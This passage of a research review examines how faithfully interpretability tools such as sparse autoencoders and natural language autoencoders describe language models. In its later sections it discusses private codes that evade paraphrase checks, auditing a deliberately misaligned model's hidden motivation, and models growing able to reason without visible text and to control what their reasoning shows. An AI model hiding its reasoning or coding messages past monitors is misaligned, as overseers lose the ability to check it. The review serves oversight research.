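| Squared reconstruction error | 0.06% to 0.31% lower |
| KL divergence from the original output, ordinary text | 1.0% to 2.6% lower |
| Accuracy on the name task | 0.88 to 2.39 points lower |

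In the name task, the model completes a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Reconstruction error, refitted probes and average divergence each favor the autoencoders trained with the penalty, but splicing those autoencoders into the model makes it worse at this task than splicing in the others, in all three pairs. The differences are small and the experiment covers one layer of an old model, but each interval for the drop in accuracy excludes zero.

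The result also limits what probes can establish about a bottleneck. A probe trained on the reconstructions may recover the grammatical subject of a sentence perfectly, even if that information is no longer in a form the frozen layers can use. The splice tests the frozen layers directly, so it is better evidence about the original model, as long as the experimenter measures performance on the task of interest as well as the loss.

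### A certificate for the spliced model

Two studies from 2026 replace informal readings of a splice with mathematical guarantees. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether measurements made through an autoencoder can put an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text. In their June paper, the limit is a sum:

spliced loss + average gap between the two losses + Δ × mismatch rate + sampling margin.

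They first collect the features that become active on a calibration text and restrict the autoencoder to those. The mismatch rate is the share of new passages that activate a feature outside this set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. At layer 30 of that model, with 10,000 test passages, the certificate is 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919 bits. This is informative because it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

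They also compute a stricter version that accounts for every set of features of the same size. The last column below shows how many test passages were needed for that version to beat a uniform guess. The clean loss was 5.3 bits.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Spliced loss (bits) | Same top token as the original | Passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | never enough |
| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7% | never enough |
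| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

Later layers are easier to certify. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the runs with and without the autoencoder, both a few layers after the splice and at the output. Reconstructions at later layers were closer to the originals, and the remaining layers amplified the difference less. Depth had hardly any effect in GPT-2 small, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

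The certificate is easy to obtain. Layer 20 passes, although splicing in the autoencoder there changes the most probable token at almost two thirds of positions. Even at layer 30, splicing changes the most probable token at a third of positions, though loss recovered would be 92% with a uniform guess as the floor. The autoencoder is also unnecessary for bounding the model's loss, since testing the model directly gives a much tighter limit of 5.5 bits. The certificate is useful as a minimum requirement, but the agreement column is better evidence of whether the features could stand in for the model.

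Some of the damage at early layers may come from the test itself. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest features for every token, whether or not the autoencoder was trained with that limit. Gao and colleagues had noticed that changing the number of active features after training can break the usual relation between reconstruction error and loss. A spliced loss of 15.7 bits is close to that of a uniform guess and far worse than the results in Mendoza-Smith's table, so the test is worth repeating with each autoencoder's own rule for selecting features.

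### The worst case under rewording

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (September 2026) report that autoencoders are less faithful in GPT-2's later layers. This seems to be the opposite conclusion about depth, but they measure something different. For a given sentence, they consider the region of activations that could result from swapping words for synonyms, and look for the smallest δ such that no single activation differs from its reconstruction by more than δ anywhere in that region. Formal verification software proves an upper limit on this δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. Both limits rose in later layers.

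| | June study | September study |
|---|---|---|
| Model showing the depth effect | Llama-3-8B | GPT-2 |
| Inputs | ordinary text | a region around each sentence |
| What the study measures | average effect on the output | largest error in any one activation |
| Later layers are | more faithful | less faithful |

Both results can be true because an error at a late layer passes through fewer layers, so it may affect the output less even if it is larger. Activations also tend to grow with depth in models of this kind, and because δ is an absolute size, it would rise even if the error stayed the same relative to the activations. Ladner and Althoff instead suggest that later layers compute more complex things that the autoencoders fail to capture. Dividing δ by the typical size of the activations at each layer would help decide between these explanations.

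Their experiments on feature descriptions matter more for someone who reads the features. They listed the 20 most active features for a sentence and for a reworded version, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For GPT-2's autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym lowered this overlap to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or about 5 out of 20. The overlap was higher for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 and 0.54. In one example, a small change in wording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

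Instability in the list of features may come from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym edits, and a faithful description of an unstable model should change too. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 to keep the worst-case error small. This lowered the proven limit on δ by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording. They attribute most of the remaining instability to GPT-2, since the retrained autoencoder follows the activations much more closely.

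### Random features and untrained networks

Even a perfect splice wouldn't show that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. The reconstruction would be exact and the splice would change nothing, but the features would have no structure to learn from.

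Real autoencoders have far fewer features, but good reconstruction still does not guarantee that they find the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

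False features can even give a lower reconstruction error than the true ones, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed in a toy model. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are active together 80% of the time, and (1, 0) is active alone the other 20%. An autoencoder that has the true directions but can use only one feature at a time captures just half of the pair whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.8. A false feature that points halfway between the two reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 in the remaining cases, for an average of 0.1. Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore mean discarding the correct one.

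Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations, whose true features are unknown, with parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 160 active features. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French.

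| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random feature directions, never trained | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, never trained | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second row looks most damaging. A language model also described that variant's features almost as accurately as it described the fully trained autoencoder's, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. In splicing tests, the variant performed nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders of an older design, and sometimes better. The two variants with a completely random part did modestly worse than fully trained autoencoders.

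Training could still move the "near random" directions a long way towards real features. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction can meet that limit and have a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third row is therefore a cleaner control. The trained autoencoder is clearly better than that control at reconstruction and editing, though barely better at probing. Training does find something that random directions lack, but much of each score doesn't depend on it.

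Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, reconstruction quality and the accuracy of feature descriptions were similar for the trained and random models. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features can only reflect the input text and how the architecture mixes it. Many of these features responded to a single token. In the trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

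Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered can't serve as the score in this control. A random network predicts text very badly with or without the splice, so the formula divides one tiny difference by another. The splice has an advantage over description scores here because it depends on what a trained model can do with the reconstruction, but it doesn't test whether a feature's description is right.

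Korznikov and colleagues' controls suggest a stricter baseline than zeros or averages. If an autoencoder with random directions and the same number of active features gave a loss of 3.5 in the earlier example, the trained one, at 3.3, would recover (3.5 − 3.3) / (3.5 − 3.0) = 40% of the difference, compared with 96.7% against zeros. Only that 40% depends on having learned the directions, so only it could count as evidence for the features themselves.

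## Bottlenecks made of text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a description in English as its bottleneck, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has no features to name after training. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 and uses it to examine new models before release.

### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. The first stays frozen and supplies a single token's activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives those activations in place of an ordinary word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to output the original activations.

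Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the guesses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and penalises it for drifting from its initial style. The reward does not depend on whether a description is true. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

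The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the original to the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the original to the mean activations).

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always outputting the mean gives an FVE of 0. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

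### Why rebuilding activations is weaker evidence

FVE gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the model uses. Suppose the activations are two independent numbers. One encodes the topic and has a variance of 9, and the other encodes whether the model will answer yes or no and has a variance of 1. A reconstruction that gets the topic exactly right and replaces the other number with its mean has an FVE of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 but loses the answer. A reconstruction that does the reverse has an FVE of 0.1 and preserves every answer.

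The score also depends on how varied the test texts are. On web text, Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, reached an FVE of about 0.75. On competition maths problems, its reconstructions of the last token's activations were less accurate than the average activations for such problems. When researchers changed only the price of a can of soup in a single problem, the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse than the average for that problem. Activations for near-identical texts differ very little, so an error that looks modest on web text can be larger than the differences between them. Gemma's reconstructions still changed with the price, so its descriptions contained some information about it.

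Splicing would test more directly whether a description preserves what the model uses. *SharedSAE*, for example, reports both FVE and splicing results for its sparse autoencoders. But no published test seems to splice an NLA's reconstructions into the model throughout a text and compare the answers. The closest experiment changed the activations at a single token.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

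In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, and also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, scaled up the difference and added it to the model's activations at the line break. When they scaled it up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit". About half the time, the steering worked and the line ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were garbled.

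They also ran a test closer to a splice, replacing the activations at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited description. Opus 4.6 behaved as before. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning. The description could still be right despite the failure on Opus 4.6, because the plan may also be stored at other tokens or layers. The success on Haiku 3.5 concerns one edited token in one poem, so it doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary behaviour the text preserves.

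Steering is a weaker test than replacement because it leaves the original activations in place, including everything the description missed. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other also largely cancels whatever the two descriptions have in common, so the edit might still work even if the description contained ten false claims and only one true one, about a rabbit.

Another experiment shows that steering does more than make the edited word more likely. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, although the edit didn't name any number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading,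 in which the added vector works much like an extra instruction in the prompt. On that reading, the result shows that this part of the model's state affects its choice, but not that the state is a belief.

A random vector is also a fairly weak control. In a later test on 65 maths problems, steering Gemma 3 27B with an edited description corrected the answer in 11 cases, but a vector made for a different, randomly chosen problem corrected it in 10. Apparently, almost any vector of that kind could correct some wrong answers.

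### Looking for codes

An NLA could also score well if its two halves learned a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while FVE kept rising. To look for less obvious codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished descriptions and measured FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected, because that removes information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result on one released NLA, where rewording did about 2% as much damage as swapping in a description of different activations.

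These tests catch codes that depend on exact wording, but they can miss codes that depend on meaning. If a verbaliser writes "yellow belly" whenever the bird is species number 57, the French translation still mentions a yellow belly, so the reconstructor can still identify the species.

Codes of this kind appeared in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. The swap is a better check than paraphrasing because a new reconstructor can use a sentence's ordinary meaning but not a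 code that the original pair developed in training. It would be worth repeating on the large NLAs, where the evidence against codes comes mainly from paraphrasing.

### False descriptions that work nearly as well

In summer 2026, a replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much it matters whether the warm start is true. The researchers used Anthropic's code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They trained one NLA on Claude's honest guesses and another on guesses Claude was told to make false. One false guess, about an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judged how well each claim fitted the text.

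| | Honest start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start barely lowered FVE but left the descriptions about ten times less plausible. Reinforcement learning raised the honestly trained NLA's FVE but also made its descriptions less plausible than they had been after the warm start.

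Training does remove some false content. In a separate run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because an unchanging sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

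The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true details account for most of it. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

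The result for the final paragraph is good evidence for the first explanation. It also suggests that the 0.7% understates how much true information the descriptions contain, since a correctly quoted last word can be part of a claim that the judge marks as false. No one has directly tested the second explanation yet, though Dingeto's small NLAs show that such codes can develop. Giving the false descriptions to the reconstructor from the honest run would help separate the two explanations. That reconstructor should do fairly well if the quoted words are enough and badly if the false claims form a code.

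These figures come from one small, fairly old model and a small training set. The judge compared claims with the text, so its ratings don't show whether the claims described the model's processing. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were plausible much more often: 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so ranking by FVE would put it below the NLA with 99.3% implausible claims.

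### Whether reconstruction can catch a single false claim

The reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to whether claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false but relevant claims harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were too noisy to judge any particular claim.

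Dingeto argues that the training objective causes the problem. If a description names the wrong king from the right dynasty, and the right name would lead to the same reconstruction, training doesn't reward the right name over the wrong one. To see how often this happens, Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each one to a false alternative. The descriptions as a whole led to good reconstructions, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a single claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases.

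That percentage is a lower bound. In a control with a topic known to be present in the activations, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the method misses specific claims at a similar rate, the true share would be nearer 8%. Like other necessity tests, this one can also miss a claim that another sentence repeats. The broader conclusion that the general subject accounts for most of the score still seems right, since paraphrased descriptions kept their score but descriptions with the content words masked didn't.

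Denamganaï's experiment from October makes the same contrast with whole descriptions. The reconstructor had to pick the description that best matched a set of activations. It picked the NLA's own description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test assumes that the NLA's own description is true, but some of the altered claims may have been false to begin with, and replacing one false claim with another gives no reason to pick the original.

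Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested what people could learn from the descriptions. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a sensible method for a maths problem or reveal when a book was written. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction replaced details useful to an auditor.

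A separate reward for truth worked better. For the last 50 training steps, a language model acting as judge rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. Accuracy rose substantially with little loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts inserted into the activations. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can check claims only against the text, so it doesn't directly test claims about what the model is planning or believes, which auditors need most.

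### Answering from the input alone

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model it supposedly describes. If the text contains the word "France" and the description mentions Paris, the describing model may have supplied Paris from its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activations and asking it the same questions.

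They studied two methods older than NLAs. Latent interpretation tuning trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the activations from all tokens at one layer. Patchscopes inserts one token's activations into a copy that has had no special training. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
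|---|---|---|
| Latent interpretation tuning | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

With Llama, the tuned describer was significantly better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly worse on the countries that foods come from. On average, though, neither method beat the text-only model, which never saw the activations. As with a concept model in which either route is enough, the scores don't show whether the describer used anything beyond the text.

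To find out whether the answers came from the target model or the describer, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target on their biographies. The describers got none of these facts right. Then they trained only the describer on the biographies. A faithful describer should have failed this time, because the target had not learned the facts. Instead, accuracy ranged from 12% to 45% for the tuned describer and from 24% to 50% for Patchscopes. Each question had at most ten possible answers, and Patchscopes is scored as correct if any of its many outputs is right, so guessing may explain the lower scores. Guessing is less likely to explain the tuned describer's 45% on favourite foods.

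The same doubt applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of what the descriptions contain. Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model is better evidence. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the model's training data found its hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have been recalling that training instead of reading the activations. This may not matter to an auditor, since the two models share that memory, but it weakens the evidence that the descriptions capture what particular activations contain.

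Bazzani and Mossing designed tests meant to be hard to answer from the input alone. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, and suggests that the activations contain information the model doesn't report when asked. The comparison isn't quite even, because the verbaliser had extra training that the text-only model lacked. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate from the text than Qwen was from the descriptions, so a capable enough model could get the information from the input.

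Another of their tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The input alone isn't enough to determine this, because it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the hint. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the NLA clearly improved the score. In related work they cite, several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than a reader with only the transcript.

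### A decoder that sees only a few concepts

An NLA's verbaliser reads the full activations, so nobody can trace which part of them led to a given sentence. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) puts a concept bottleneck in front of the describing model, a language model called the decoder. For each token, an encoder selects 16 of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder receives only those concepts and a question about the model under study. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

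The comparison model, LatentQA, is essentially the tuned describer that Li and colleagues tested. It has the same decoder but reads the full activations instead of the bottleneck. After enough training, the decoder with the bottleneck was about as accurate as LatentQA at identifying what Llama 3.1 8B assumed about a user's age or gender. A version whose encoder came from an ordinary sparse autoencoder did badly, so training the encoder and decoder together mattered.

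Huang and colleagues also removed the bottleneck after training and gave the decoder the full activations, which it had never seen in that form. Accuracy on the user questions fell for well-trained decoders. The unfamiliar input can explain this drop, but the loss of concepts can't. On one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions), removing the bottleneck instead more than tripled how often the decoder recognised what was happening. Unfamiliar inputs would normally lower a score, so this increase is strong evidence that the 16 concepts had left out something important.

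Without the bottleneck, the decoder has the same architecture as LatentQA but did substantially better on the jailbreaks. The two therefore learned different things in training, so a comparison with LatentQA alone can't isolate what the bottleneck loses.

The decoder's answers depend on the selected concepts, but they can still be wrong about the model under study. In one experiment, the decoder attributed refusals of harmful requests to legal liability about half the time, whereas the model usually cited user safety. In 48 of 50 cases, an active concept had a description that included legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues treat as independent support for the decoder's explanation. The same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too. Measuring how often that happens would show how strongly the 48 cases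 support the explanation.

### Written reasoning

The most widely used text bottleneck is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is only a partial bottleneck, because the model still has access to the question while it answers. The simplest test compares the model's accuracy with and without the written steps. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems with them and 20% when it must answer immediately, it needed to write something to solve most of the problems. That doesn't show that it needed those particular steps, since writing any text gives the model more computation before it answers. Replacing the steps with unrelated text of the same length would control for this.

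Findings from late 2026 suggest that the gap is closing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

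A large gap measured on last year's model is therefore poor evidence about this year's. As the gap shrinks, the model can solve more problems either with or without writing, and accuracy on those problems can't show whether the answer came from the written steps. Researchers can still use the problems that a model fails without writing, since the text is more likely to be necessary for those. For the others, it would be more informative to change a written step and check whether the answer changes to match. Even when the writing is necessary, a model that can control what its reasoning shows may write steps that help it without revealing everything that matters.

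Open NLAs don't yet reliably read the unwritten part of a model's reasoning. When Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had to answer competition maths problems immediately, they got 15% and 18% right, respectively. On the 123 easiest problems, only 16% of the NLA descriptions taken just before a correct answer resembled a chain of reasoning, for each model. Before wrong answers, one of 78 descriptions did for Gemma and none of 78 did for Llama.
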